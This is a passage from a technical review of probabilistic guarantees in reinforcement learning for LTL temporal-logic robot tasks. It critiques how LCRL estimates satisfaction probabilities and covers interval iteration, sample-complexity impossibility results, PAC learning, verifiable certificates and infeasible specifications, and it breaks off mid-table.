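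If the updates start from 1, then after k sweeps over all states with exact probabilities, p(s) is the greatest probability of staying out of the violation sinks for k steps. In the limit, it is the greatest probability of never entering one. This limit exceeds the maximum satisfaction probability whenever the robot can improve its chance of avoiding a violation by giving up on the task.

Suppose the robot of the running example starts in a safe cell where it can stand still. The only way to A and B leads past C, where the robot has a 0.3 chance of sliding in, and there is no danger after that. The maximum satisfaction probability is therefore 0.7, but the counting estimate is 1, because the robot can avoid C forever by standing still. An operator would take this estimate for a certificate that the robot can complete the task without risk.

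The estimate was correct in the small case with "short" and "long" because every strategy there eventually succeeds or fails. Adding the "wait" action would keep the estimate at 1, because updates that start from above converge to the largest solution of the equation instead of the smallest. The method works again if it keeps a lower bound as well as an upper bound and separately handles places where the robot can wait.

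### Why the grid tests did not reveal the error

In the preprint, Hasanbeig and colleagues compared the counting estimate with PRISM's exact results. They report identical results on two grids, and the maximum error on the larger one fell steadily during learning.

The larger grid has 40×40 cells. The robot must visit an intermediate area, then reach a target and stay there, while avoiding the unsafe regions. Each action takes it to the intended cell with probability 0.85 and otherwise to a random cell in the neighbourhood. The robot can wait safely only at the target, where it is certain to stand still. From any ordinary cell, some series of slips leads into an unsafe region, and over unlimited time such a series occurs with probability 1. The maximum probability of avoiding a violation therefore equals the maximum probability of completing the task, as long as the automaton also rejects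 a robot that reaches the target too early. The agreement with PRISM is evidence that the counting and updating work, but the problem with waiting could not have appeared on this grid.

The agreement on the other grid is harder to explain. That grid has 3×3 cells, the goal is ◇□t, and a robot that enters the top row is trapped. The automaton for this goal can postpone its jump indefinitely, and before the jump no label leads to a sink. A trapped robot that never jumps avoids every violation sink, so the published update leaves the top-row cells at 1, although their true probability is 0. Either the comparison left out these cells or the program that produced the results differed from the published one. The 2018 paper reports the same comparison on the same regions, so it adds no independent evidence.

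Hasanbeig's 2020 thesis still has a section on this calculation. *LCRL* (Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate, 2022), a paper on their software, reports learned values instead, and the algorithm in the 2023 article returns only a policy.

### Rescaling the learned value

The replacement in the 2023 article is one line:

Pr_max = (1 − η) U / r_p

Here U is the return of the optimal policy from the given state. In practice the program uses the largest Q-value in that state. The value formula needs no counters or extra computation. In the one-state system it gives the right answer if the table starts at zero, because the robot never earns a reward there and U stays at 0.

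Hasanbeig and colleagues state the formula for a discount factor η "close enough to 1", the same phrase as in their optimality theorem. But the formula is generally exact only in the limit as η approaches 1, because the return also includes partial credit for failing runs. An η high enough for the theorem is therefore not enough to make the formula exact.

Suppose the optimal policy satisfies the specification with probability 0.6, and each failing run earns 3 rewards before it gets stuck. With perfectly learned values, the formula gives

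0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9³) = 0.708 at η = 0.9,

0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.99³) = 0.612 at η = 0.99.

Even exact values can therefore only overestimate the satisfaction probability, which is the dangerous direction of error for a safety claim. The excess is at most (1 − η) times the average number of rewards per run, counting satisfying runs as zero. In the example that average is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the excess is at most 0.12 at η = 0.9 and 0.012 at η = 0.99. If no policy can satisfy the specification and every run earns 3 rewards, the formula still gives a probability of 0.271 at η = 0.9.

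Raising η shrinks this error but slows the learning. For example, if an accepting state loops back to itself and earns a reward at every step, each update with a learning rate of 0.9 multiplies the gap between the Q-value and its limit by 0.1 + 0.9η. Starting from zero, the Q-value comes within 1% of the limit after about 100 updates at η = 0.95 and about 510 at η = 0.99. The Q-values of earlier states converge later because they depend on this one. Stopping early therefore often gives an estimate that is too low, and at a low η the two errors can partly cancel.

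The estimate also depends on the starting values of Q, which the article allows to be any finite numbers. Programmers sometimes choose high ones to encourage exploration. In the one-state system every step is unrewarded and therefore undiscounted, so the update leaves Q unchanged. If r_p = 1, η = 0.95 and Q starts at 5, the formula gives 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 however long the training lasts. A starting value of 20 gives a probability of 1, the same error as in the counting estimate.

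The learning rate is also a problem. The usual convergence proof for Q-learning requires it to shrink over time, but the article lists a fixed rate of 0.9 for every tabular experiment. Suppose a single action succeeds with probability 0.9, and success is worth 1 on the probability scale and failure 0. The estimate is then at most 0.1 after any failure and at least 0.9 after any success. Its long-run average is 0.9, but its standard deviation stays at about 0.27 however long training continues, so the final estimate depends heavily on the last few outcomes. One failure can also make the learner abandon the best action until a random exploratory move tries it again.

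### How the estimates compare with exact results

Hasanbeig and colleagues describe their results as comparable to those of model checking wherever a comparison is possible. Their estimates are averages over ten trials. For the 14 finite benchmarks whose true maximum is 1, the estimates lie between 0.947 and 0.995. These benchmarks cannot show the upward error, because a policy that always succeeds has no failing runs that could receive partial credit. The other finite benchmarks are more informative. In the frozen-lake tasks, a robot crosses a slippery grid, and in the Pacman tasks, the player must eat two pieces of food without being caught by a ghost.

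| Benchmark | States | Episodes | LCRL estimate | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen-lake-1 | 120 | 400 | 0.949 ± 0.050 | 0.9983 |
| frozen-lake-2 | 400 | 2,000 | 0.971 ± 0.024 | 0.9982 |
| frozen-lake-3 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 0.969 ± 0.019 | 0.9720 |
| frozen-lake-4 | 120 | 2,000 | 0.846 ± 0.135 | 0.9728 |
| frozen-lake-5 | 400 | 7,000 | 0.735 ± 0.235 | 0.9722 |
| frozen-lake-6 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 0.947 ± 0.011 | 0.9467 |
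| pacman-sml | 729,000 | 80,000 | 0.290 ± 0.035 | timed out |
| pacman-lrg | 4,251,000 | 180,000 | 0.282 ± 0.049 | timed out |

Five of the six frozen-lake averages are below the exact value, and the sixth agrees with it to three decimal places. "Comparable" fairly describes four of them, but not those for frozen-lake-4 and frozen-lake-5, which are too low by 0.13 and 0.24. The size of the model does not explain these errors. Frozen-lake-6 also requires visits to four regions in order, and its grid has four times as many cells as frozen-lake-5's, yet its estimate is almost exact after fewer episodes. The fixed learning rate may be part of the cause.

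The figures after the ± sign are also puzzling. The article calls them standard errors of ten trials, but ten numbers between 0 and 1 with an average of 0.735 can have a standard error of at most about 0.15. The reported 0.235 must therefore be something else, unless some estimates fell outside that range. In 11 of the 14 rows with a true maximum of 1, the average and the ± figure add up to exactly 1. This would happen if the figure is a standard error and every trial but one gave 1, or if the figure is the distance from the average to the best trial. Printing the individual results would settle this. It would also show whether the average of 0.735 came from, for example, ten runs that all ended near that value, or seven or eight runs near 0.97 and two or three near zero. In the second case the engineer could discard the failed runs.

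In a separate test in the 2022 paper, Hasanbeig and colleagues trained ten policies on frozen-lake-1 for each of 25 combinations of η and learning rate, and ran each policy 100 times. About 95.7% of the 25,000 runs met the specification, with averages for individual settings ranging from 88.9% to 99.5%. The learned policies failed about 1,080 times, compared with about 43 expected failures for optimal policies. The low estimate of 0.949 in the results table may therefore partly reflect suboptimal policies, although the settings differed slightly.

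This test is too easy to show whether the method is robust to η, although the 2022 paper presents it as evidence that the method is robust to its settings. The task is only to reach a region, so a failing run receives no reward, and the rescaled return equals the satisfaction probability at every η between 0 and 1. The first three frozen-lake rows cannot reveal the upward error for the same reason.

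PRISM timed out on both versions of Pacman, so there are no exact values to compare the estimates with. An estimate from learning would be most useful in such cases, but it is also hardest to trust. The Q-table for the large version has up to 128 million entries, and 180,000 episodes of at most 4,000 steps allow fewer than six updates per entry on average, which suggests that the estimate of 0.282 is too low. But η was only 0.95, which could make the estimate too high. If play continues after Pacman has eaten both pieces of food, an episode that earns 20 rewards before a ghost catches Pacman gets a credit of 0.64. The true maximum could therefore be above or below 0.282. The small spread between the ten trials does not rule out either error, because trials with the same settings can share the same bias.

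### What to record beside the estimate

An engineer who reports a value estimate should give η and the average number of rewards that failing runs earned, because together they bound how much the estimate can be too high. The engineer should also give the table's starting values and the learning rate. Training again at a higher η helps too. If the estimate clearly falls and both runs have converged, partial credit is the likely reason. For a counting estimate, η is irrelevant, and the engineer should instead list the violation sinks and any places where the robot can wait without entering one.

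Both estimates need visit counts, and a total for the whole run is not enough. After 200 attempts at "long", the robot has left the state only about 100 times, so the sampling error on a success probability of 0.9 is about 0.03. A rare transition into a sink may have occurred only twice. For the value formula, the counts also show which entries still hold their starting values.

Researchers should report the result of each trial, or at least the lowest, the highest and a clearly defined measure of spread. If the engineer plans to deploy the policy from one trial, the average over ten trials is the wrong number to quote.

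Finally, the estimate needs a check that does not use the same tables. If a model is available, PRISM can evaluate the learned policy, as Shao and Kwiatkowska did. Otherwise the engineer can fix the policy and run it again. These runs measure how often it reaches a target or enters a forbidden region, but not whether it will keep returning to A and B. Anyone who uses the counting estimate should also test it first on the one-state system, which takes seconds. A program that returns 1 there will make the same mistake wherever the robot can wait safely without finishing its task.

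## Obtaining a bound that holds after finitely many samples

Neither LCRL estimate comes with an error bound that holds when training stops. Getting one requires upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability that account for the difference between observed frequencies and true probabilities. Researchers in statistical model checking, which draws conclusions about a system from simulated runs, have a procedure that does this for finite models. The procedure needs some prior knowledge of the model, and for most LTL formulas no algorithm can do without it.

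### Bracketing the value from both sides

Suppose first that the engineer knows the transition probabilities. Interval iteration keeps a lower bound L and an upper bound U for each product state. L starts at 1 in the accepting end components and at 0 everywhere else. U starts at 0 in states that cannot reach such a component and at 1 everywhere else. The program updates both tables with the rule from the counting estimate, using the true probabilities. In the earlier choice between "short" and "long", L takes the values 0.7, 0.8 and 0.85, and U takes the values 0.95, 0.925 and 0.9125 as before, so after three rounds the true maximum must lie between 0.85 and 0.9125.

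With the "wait" action, U would stay at 1, as in the one-state system of the previous section. To prevent this, the program collapses each end component into a single state and keeps only the actions that can lead out of it. A state with "wait" is an end component by itself, so the program drops "wait", and U falls towards 0.9 again. A component that has no way out and is not accepting gets U = 0. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, trace the two-sided method to Brázdil and colleagues (2014) and to Haddad and Monmege.

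Computing U takes extra work, but it is needed because L can almost stop changing while it is still far from the true value. Consider a task in which each step succeeds with probability 0.01, fails with probability 0.01 and otherwise repeats. The true value is 0.5. After 114 rounds, L rises by less than 0.001 per round but has only reached 0.45. U is then 0.55, and the gap of 0.1 between the two bounds shows that the calculation has not yet converged.

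The lower value, L, certifies a policy. If L is 0.85, the calculation has found a policy that succeeds with probability at least 0.85. U only limits what the best policy could achieve, but if it is below 0.95, an operator who requires 0.95 knows that further training cannot reach it. To extract the policy, the program should record in each state the action that last raised L. Choosing any action that matches the final L is unsafe, because "wait" also matches it once L has converged.

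### Intervals in place of frequencies

If the probabilities are unknown, the program puts a confidence interval around each one. It computes L with the least favourable probabilities in the intervals and U with the most favourable. *What Are the Odds?* (Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft, 2024) describes the usual method, which divides the permitted error equally among the transitions. With 100 transitions and a total error of 0.05, each interval may be wrong with probability 0.0005, so all of them are correct with at least 95% confidence. The product model does not require dividing the error further, because the engineer knows how the automaton moves and only the robot's own transitions need intervals.

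Ashok and colleagues use a simple version. Let n be the number of times the robot has taken action a in state s, and δ_T the error allowed for one transition. The program lowers each observed frequency by

c = √(ln(1/δ_T) / 2n),

but not below zero, and calls the result P̂. The updates are

L(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) L(s′)

U(s, a) = Σ P̂(s, a, s′) U(s′) + (1 − Σ P̂(s, a, s′)).

The lowered frequencies add up to less than 1, and the missing probability counts as certain failure in L and certain success in U. In the paper's example, an action leads to the goal or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each, and five attempts happen to give one success and four failures. With δ_T = 0.1, c is about 0.48, so the lowered frequencies are 0 for the goal and 0.32 for the dead end, and the value lies between 0 and 0.68. This interval is wide but contains the true value of 0.5, whereas the raw frequency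 of 0.2 is far from it. After 500 attempts the interval would be roughly 0.45 to 0.55.

The program also has to learn which transitions exist, since a set of states that looks closed may have an exit that the robot has not yet taken. Suppose the engineer knows a number p_min such that every possible transition has at least that probability. The chance of missing an exit in n attempts is then at most (1 − p_min)^n, so the program needs

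n ≥ ln δ_T / ln(1 − p_min)

attempts at each action that the component uses. For p_min = 0.01 and δ_T = 0.001 this is 688. Ashok and colleagues use the test to lower U safely, because their task is to reach a given goal. For an LTL formula the test must also protect L: if an apparently accepting component has an unseen exit into C, setting L to 1 there would certify a policy that will eventually fail.

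They ran the method for 30 minutes on each of 11 MDPs, once given the number of successors of every action and once given only p_min. These are five of the results.

| Model | States | U − L, successors given | U − L, only p_min |
|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.00058 | 0.0086 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.00007 | 0.0586 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.00945 | 0.171 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 0 | 0.8667 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.0057 | 1 |

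With the successors given, the gap was below 0.01 on all 11 models. With only p_min given, it was below 0.1 on five models, and on two it stayed at 1, which gives no information. Where the gap was exactly 0, the graph of possible transitions presumably determined the answer, because frequencies cannot produce a gap of 0. The results were still a large advance over the algorithm of Brázdil and colleagues, which also needed p_min and would have had to take about 10^338 steps on the consensus model before its first update.

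Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) report in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that most programs of this kind contain a statistical error. The program computes its intervals, checks whether U and L are close, and collects more data if they are not. But an ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size chosen in advance, and here the sample size depends on the data. A program that keeps checking will eventually compute an interval that excludes the true value. Kueffner and colleagues found six earlier works that use the whole error allowance at every check, which invalidates the correctness proofs in those works.

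Ashok and colleagues avoid the error by halving the allowed probability of a wrong bound at each look at the data. With a total of 0.05, the tenth look may use only 0.05/1,024, which makes a Hoeffding interval about 1.7 times as wide as for a single look. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals built to hold at all sample sizes at once. Their program needs on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best.

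### How small errors grow over long runs

The task with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98 also shows why these methods need so much data. Suppose the engineer knows each of the two small probabilities only to within 0.005. If success has probability 0.005 and failure 0.015, the value is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. If the two are swapped, it is 0.75. An error of half a percentage point per step has such a large effect because an attempt lasts 50 steps on average. The update of Ashok and colleagues gives an even wider range, 0.2 to 0.8, because it ignores the upper ends of the intervals.

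Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a precision of ±0.005 for one probability at 95% confidence with ln(40) / (2 × 0.005²), or about 74,000, samples. Guaranteeing that precision for both probabilities together at the same confidence takes about 88,000.

Some of these samples are unnecessary. Hoeffding's inequality does not use the fact that an event with probability 0.01 varies much less than a fair coin toss. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which is computed directly from the binomial distribution, would reach the same precision after about 2,300 samples if 1% of them were successes. Meggendorfer and colleagues report that better intervals, together with some use of the model's structure, reduce the number of samples by up to two orders of magnitude.

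Estimating each probability separately makes the bound looser than it needs to be. Of 74,000 steps, about 1,480 end in success or failure, and the share of successes among them estimates the value. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error of this estimate by 0.035, compared with 0.25 when the bound is calculated from separate intervals.

### Two models that produce the same data

Better statistics cannot help with a transition the robot has never seen. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, build their impossibility proof on a pair of models. In both, a robot in state g can choose "left" or "right". In the first model, "left" leads to the goal h with probability p, "right" leads to a dead end with probability p, and otherwise the robot stays in g. The second model swaps the two actions. The specification is ◇h. However small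 p is, repeating the correct action forever satisfies the specification with probability 1, while repeating the wrong one satisfies it with probability 0.

Until the robot leaves g for the first time, both models produce exactly the same data. After N steps the robot has still not left with probability at least (1 − p)^N. In that case the learner can do no better than guess, and in at least one of the two models it is wrong at least half the time. To keep its chance of error below δ it therefore needs

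½ (1 − p)^N ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.05 this is about 2,300 steps at p = 0.001 and 2.3 million at p = 0.000001. For any N the engineer fixes in advance, a small enough p requires more than N steps. The argument still holds if the learner can sample any state directly.

Yang and colleagues extend this to every LTL formula that no fixed number of steps can decide. They look for a run that satisfies the formula by repeating a loop forever, but could violate it by leaving the loop after any number of laps. A run that violates the formula by looping forever, but could satisfy it by leaving, also works. The rare transition is then the one that leaves the loop. This result covers the running example, because entering C after any number of laps violates the formula. Only formulas with a fixed horizon, such as "A holds now and at the next step", allow a finite-sample guarantee across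 all models.

In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) independently proved that, for safety alone, no sample size computed from the numbers of states and actions, the formula, the precision and the confidence can be enough. For example, the robot can stay in one room or move to another and stay there, and one of the rooms has a tiny probability of an unsafe event at each step. A learner that has seen no such event cannot know which room to choose.

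They also conclude that no translation of formulas into discounted rewards of the usual step-by-step kind can guarantee that a nearly optimal reward means a nearly optimal satisfaction probability. With ordinary discounted rewards, a small error in the transition probabilities causes only a small error in the value, but the two rooms show that it can greatly change the probability of staying safe. They leave open whether some translation preserves the exact optimum without depending on the unknown probabilities.

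Yang and colleagues conjecture that, with the discount held fixed, the reward objectives of methods such as LCRL can be learned from finitely many samples. This cannot hold for the later LCRL rule, which leaves unrewarded steps undiscounted. The correct action in g then has the same value for every p, so the argument with two models still applies. The conjecture is plausible for the rule of Bozkurt and colleagues, which discounts every step, but the guarantee would help little here. With γ = 0.99999 and p = 0.000001, the correct action has a value of about 0.09 and the wrong one has a value of 0, so a learner with a permitted error of 0.1 could choose either.

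The theorems still allow some useful bounds. In tests of a fixed policy, the runs that reach h give a lower bound for ◇h whatever p is, as in the earlier test of "always long". The same kind of test gives only an upper bound for □¬C. The running example includes □¬C, so its only defensible lower bound is 0 without further knowledge about the model.

### Knowledge that restores the guarantee

The engineer can add a deadline to the specification, for example "visit A and B within 200 steps and avoid C throughout". Errors in the probabilities then accumulate over at most 200 steps, but the certificate no longer covers anything after step 200. In the task with probabilities 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, a deadline of ten steps lowers the true success probability to 0.091. An uncertainty of ±0.005 then gives a range of 0.046 to 0.137, much narrower than the range of 0.25 to 0.75 without a deadline.

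To keep the infinite specification, the engineer has to know something about the model. A value for p_min is often the easiest to justify. For example, Ashok and colleagues mention chemical reaction systems, where bounds on the reaction rates are typically available. The value has to come from such knowledge because the smallest frequency in the data is not evidence about transitions that never occurred. Fu and Topcu (2014) instead relied on knowing which transitions are possible and how long the system takes to settle into its long-run behaviour.

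*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) uses a related quantity, the recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, a finite system eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves and keeps revisiting. The policy's ε-recurrence time is the smallest number of steps within which a run visits every state of such a set twice, with probability at least 1 − ε. The MDP's ε-recurrence time T is the largest of these values over all deterministic policies on the product states. In the model with states g and h, T grows as p shrinks, so knowing T rules out arbitrarily small values of p.

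Their algorithm treats an action in a given state as unknown until the robot has tried it k times. In the learned model, unknown actions lead to an imaginary accepting state, so that the best policy for that model seeks them out. The program computes this policy, runs it for T steps, updates the counts and starts again. It stops when the policy can reach no unknown action within T steps. For N states and K actions, Perez and colleagues set

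k = N²T² ln(2NK/δ) / (2ε²)

and prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the maximum. The total number of steps taken with a clearly worse policy is bounded by a polynomial in N, K, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

The proof has a small gap. It applies Hoeffding's inequality to one next state, but the stated result covers all next states at once. Dividing δ by a further factor of N fixes this and changes k only through the logarithm.

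The formula requires many samples even for a tiny task. Perez and colleagues tested a grid with 12 product states and four actions, in which the robot must keep visiting two cells and avoid a trap. With T = 19, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 71 million samples of each action in each state, or 97 million with the correction, to guarantee that the policy is within 0.3 of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy they observed was optimal. In another small example, far fewer samples were usually enough, and they conclude that k may be larger than necessary in practice.

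An engineer who knows only p_min can still obtain a bound on T, because they prove that

T ≤ 2N ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^N).

On the same grid, p_min is 0.2 and the bound is about 22 billion steps, while the true value is 19. The guarantee still holds in principle, but nobody could run the algorithm with that T.

One of their intermediate results is more useful for a certificate than the main theorem. Once the counts are high enough, the final policy's satisfaction probability in the learned model is within 3ε of its true value. Subtracting 3ε from the learned model's value therefore gives a lower bound on the true satisfaction probability of the policy that the robot will use.

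### Holding a chosen probability during learning

All of these methods allow any number of failures while the robot collects data, which is acceptable in a simulator but not for a drone that has to deliver parcels while it learns. *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning* (Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya, 2021) describes a method meant to satisfy the specification with a chosen probability in every episode, including the first. The reward is for a separate objective, such as flying over areas worth monitoring.

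The specification must have a deadline, and the learner's state includes the time left. The engineer has to know which transitions are possible and which have probability at least 1 − ε. It must be possible to reach acceptance from every state through these likely transitions, and no single step may increase the distance to acceptance by more than one. If the distance is d and k steps remain, a robot that heads straight for acceptance can afford (k − d)/2 slips, since each slip costs one step and needs another to undo it. Its chance of success is therefore at least

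Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(k−i), summed over i from 0 to ⌊(k − d)/2⌋.

Before training, the program removes every action whose worst possible outcome would leave this bound below the required probability. The robot explores freely among the remaining actions. If none remain, it moves toward an accepting state.

In a simulation on an 8×8 grid, a drone had to collect a parcel, deliver it and return within 62 steps. The required probability of success was 0.7, and the drone succeeded in 85.3% of 400,000 episodes. Ordinary Q-learning with a reward for completing the task succeeded in 35.8%, because it failed so often in early episodes.

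Aksaray and colleagues state as a theorem that every episode meets the required probability, but a small example contradicts it. Five cells lie in a line with the goal at one end, and the robot starts one cell from the goal with seven steps left. Each move goes as intended with probability 0.9, and otherwise the robot moves one cell away from the goal, or stays put at the far end. The required probability is 0.728, and the robot explores by moving away whenever the rule permits. It may do so twice, which leaves it three cells away with five steps left, and then it must head for the goal. If that move succeeds, it is two cells away with four steps left and may explore once more, because three successful moves in a row have probability 0.9³ = 0.729. If the move fails, it needs four in a row, which has probability 0.656. Altogether it succeeds with probability

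0.9 × 0.729 + 0.1 × 0.656 = 0.722.

The shortfall is small, but the mistake in the proof is general. The proof sorts runs by their last exploratory action and applies the bound from that action onwards. But whether an action is the last depends on what happens after it. The robot explores again after a lucky move and uses up its surplus, and nothing makes up the deficit after an unlucky one. The guarantee holds if the robot, once forced to head for acceptance, stops exploring until it gets there. In the example, this raises the success probability to at least 0.918.

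### Freezing the policy

An engineer who already has a learned policy can avoid most of this work by testing only that policy. The engineer turns off exploration, fixes a rule for breaking ties between actions, and keeps the automaton state as the policy's memory. The product model is then a Markov chain, so the program no longer has to consider every action.

Perez and colleagues sketch such a test. The robot makes C independent runs of T steps each. For each run, the program draws a graph of the transitions that occurred and finds the set of states in which the run ended up circulating. If this set meets the acceptance condition, the run counts as a success. With

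C ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs, the observed share of successes is within 2ε of the true satisfaction probability, with confidence 1 − δ. One ε covers runs that had not yet settled after T steps, and the other covers sampling error.

On their grid, with the same ε, δ and T as before, the test takes 600 runs, or 11,400 steps, for an error of at most 0.1. The algorithm that searches for a good policy may need more than three billion samples on the same grid. The comparison is a little unfair because the test does not find a policy or show that it is the best one, but the test is enough for an operator who only wants to know whether this robot will work.

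The engineer must collect new runs after fixing the policy. If the engineer tests ten policies and picks the one with the best result, each test may use only a tenth of δ, which raises C from 600 to about 1,060. The engineer still has to choose T from outside knowledge. Too large a T only wastes time, but if T is too small, the program may count a run as successful before the run has entered C.

### Certificates that others can check

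The bounds so far depend on the program that computed them, and such programs contain errors, as the counting estimate showed. A separate certificate lets somebody else confirm the result with a much simpler program. For an upper bound, it is enough to publish a number u(s) for each product state, equal to 1 in the accepting components, with

u(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) u(s′) for every action a.

These are the constraints of the linear programme from the first section, so it does not matter how the program found the numbers.

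A lower-bound certificate gives each state s a number l(s) between 0 and 1 and an action a, with l(s) ≤ Σ P(s, a, s′) l(s′). States from which acceptance is impossible must have l = 0. The inequality alone is not enough, because "wait" satisfies it with l = 1. The certificate therefore also gives each state a whole-number rank, which is 0 in the accepting components. At every other state where l is positive, the chosen action must have some chance of leading to a state of lower rank. "Wait" fails this check because it always returns to the same state. "Long" passes with l = 0.9, because 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9 and it can reach the accepting component directly.

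In *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (2025), Chatterjee and colleagues develop certificates of this kind for finite MDPs. They prove the method sound in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, which also gives them a formally verified checker. They also extend the model checker Storm to produce the certificates.

A checker goes through the transitions once and solves no equations. For an LTL formula, it must also confirm that each claimed accepting end component really is one. If the probabilities come from data, the inequalities must hold for the least favourable values in the confidence intervals. The checker can confirm the calculation, but the confidence level still depends on how the engineer collected the samples and on whether p_min or the list of possible transitions was correct.

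## What the learner does when the specification cannot be satisfied

Training sometimes ends with a policy that fails in every run, or in too many. The formula may be contradictory, so no robot could satisfy it anywhere. It may be infeasible for this robot in this building. The best policy may succeed often, but less often than the operator requires. Or a good policy may exist that the learner has not found yet. A run without rewards looks the same in all four cases, so rewards alone cannot distinguish them, but each case has its own check.

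### Finding the reason for the failure

The check that needs the least computation uses only the automaton. A formula such as □◇A ∧ ◇□¬A is contradictory because it requires visiting A infinitely often and also eventually never visiting it again. A program can detect this by searching for a cycle that is reachable from the automaton's starting state and passes through every accepting set. If there is none, the automaton accepts nothing. *DeepLTL* (2024) describes a depth-first search for such cycles in automata with one accepting set. The search follows every path from the current state to an accepting state, then continues until the path returns to a state already on it. *DeepLTL* uses these paths to show a policy the possible ways of completing a task, but if the search finds none from the starting state, the formula is contradictory.

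The result of the check depends on which labels the automaton allows. ◇(A ∧ B) is logically consistent but infeasible on the robot's grid, where no cell has both labels. For the running example, Hasanbeig and colleagues removed the transitions labelled A ∧ B, because the robot cannot be in both places at once. If an engineer did the same for ◇(A ∧ B), the check would report a contradiction, although the formula could be satisfied in a building where A and B overlap.

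A program tests for infeasibility by searching the product model for a reachable accepting end component. This requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. A 2019 conference paper by Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues gives the example of a robot on a 10×10 grid that must keep photographing a moving target and visiting a user to upload the pictures, without ever hitting an obstacle. When the robot's actions always work as intended, the learned policy has satisfaction probability 1. When the robot performs a random other action one time in five, the maximum satisfaction probability drops to 0, because every trip carries some risk of a collision and the task requires infinitely many trips.

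The satisfaction probability is 0 however small that risk is. If each trip had a one-in-a-million chance of ending in a collision, the robot would still make about a million trips on average before colliding. An infeasible specification can therefore describe a job that the robot does well for years, and the engineer may only need to add a deadline.

In an unknown model, a learner that has never reached an accepting end component cannot conclude that none exists unless it has outside knowledge, such as p_min.

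If the specification is feasible but the operator wants a success probability of 0.95, the relevant check is an upper bound on the maximum satisfaction probability, such as U in interval iteration. If that bound is below 0.95, no policy can reach the target. Maximising the satisfaction probability still makes sense, since some policies are better than others, and the operator can decide whether the best one is good enough.

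The learner should explore further only if the bound leaves room for improvement. On frozen-lake-5, LCRL's average estimate was far too low, so an operator who required 0.9 and had no model checker might have given up on a feasible task. In Pacman, an even clearer case, Hasanbeig and colleagues report in the 2019 preprint that ordinary Q-learning with a reward for winning did not win a single game, while LCRL found a stable winning policy after almost 80,000 episodes.

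### Why a zero probability calls for another rule

If every policy has satisfaction probability 0, then every policy maximises it, including one that drives straight into C. The optimality theorem of the 2023 article still holds, but it no longer helps to choose which policy the robot should follow.

The problem also arises in feasible tasks. If the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9, one run in ten reaches a state from which no policy can succeed, such as the violation sinks in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020). The robot must still act there. However, LCRL ends a training episode when it reaches a violation sink, so the Q-values of the states beyond it stay as they were initialized. A robot that clips the corner of C has not learned to leave it, and its next action depends on how the software breaks ties.

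### Counting accepting sets

Hasanbeig and colleagues define one policy with satisfaction probability 0 as closer to satisfying the specification than another if its runs "cross a larger number of distinct accepting sets". They state as a corollary that LCRL converges to a closest policy when no policy can satisfy the specification. The same definition and corollary appear in Hasanbeig's thesis and in the 2019 preprint, whose abstract calls the resulting policies "best available".

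The conference paper has a slightly different definition, which counts every intersection with an accepting set, including repeat crossings of the same set. The difference matters for the robot with the camera, because any policy that can complete one round of the task can cross every accepting set. Counting all intersections therefore favours a robot that completes a thousand rounds over one that completes a single round, whereas counting distinct sets does not. Hasanbeig and colleagues present the learned policy as the closest to satisfaction, but their evidence is a learning curve over 800,000 episodes, and they do not report how many rounds the robot completed before it hit something.

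Neither definition covers how to compare policies whose results vary from run to run. One policy may cross three sets in some runs and none in others, while another always crosses one. The engineer could compare the policies by their best runs, worst runs or averages, and the ranking may depend on which is used.

The first step in the proof of the corollary is that a run that fails earns only finitely many rewards, and the run that crosses the most distinct accepting sets is supposed to have the highest return. The second step is to conclude that the learned policy ends up circulating among states that cross as many accepting sets as possible. But the first step compares single runs, while a policy produces a distribution over runs and Q-learning maximises the average return.

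The conclusion about where the robot ends up does not follow either. Suppose the state includes the list of accepting sets still to be visited, as in the automaton of Oura and colleagues or the "embedded" automaton of *Reinforcement Learning Based Temporal Logic Control with Soft Constraints* (2021). Oura and colleagues prove that the states a policy keeps revisiting in the long run then contain rewarded transitions for either all the accepting sets or none. If the specification is infeasible, the list eventually stops refilling, so the robot collects all its rewards before it settles into those states. A policy that visits A once and then stays put therefore earns as much as one that returns to A forever.

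### What the learner maximises instead

The return formula shows what LCRL's ranking really is. When the satisfaction probability is 0, only the partial credit for failing runs remains, and the scaled return of a policy is

E[1 − η^J],

where J is the number of rewards in a run and E denotes the average over runs. Dividing by 1 − η does not change the ranking, and it turns the credit for a single run into 1 + η + … + η^(J−1), which tends to J as η approaches 1. A learner with η close to 1 therefore maximises the expected number of rewards. With η close to 0, each run's credit is almost 1 if it earns any reward and 0 otherwise, so the learner maximises the chance of earning at least one.

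Suppose the robot must keep visiting four regions, A, B, D and E, and E is unreachable. One corridor leads to A and then a dead end. Another has a gate that opens with probability 0.4 and gives access to A, B and D, but if the gate stays shut, the robot is stuck and reaches none of them. The first corridor has a scaled return of 1 − η and the second has 0.4 × (1 − η³).

| η | One sure reward | 40% chance of three |
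|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.100 | 0.108 |

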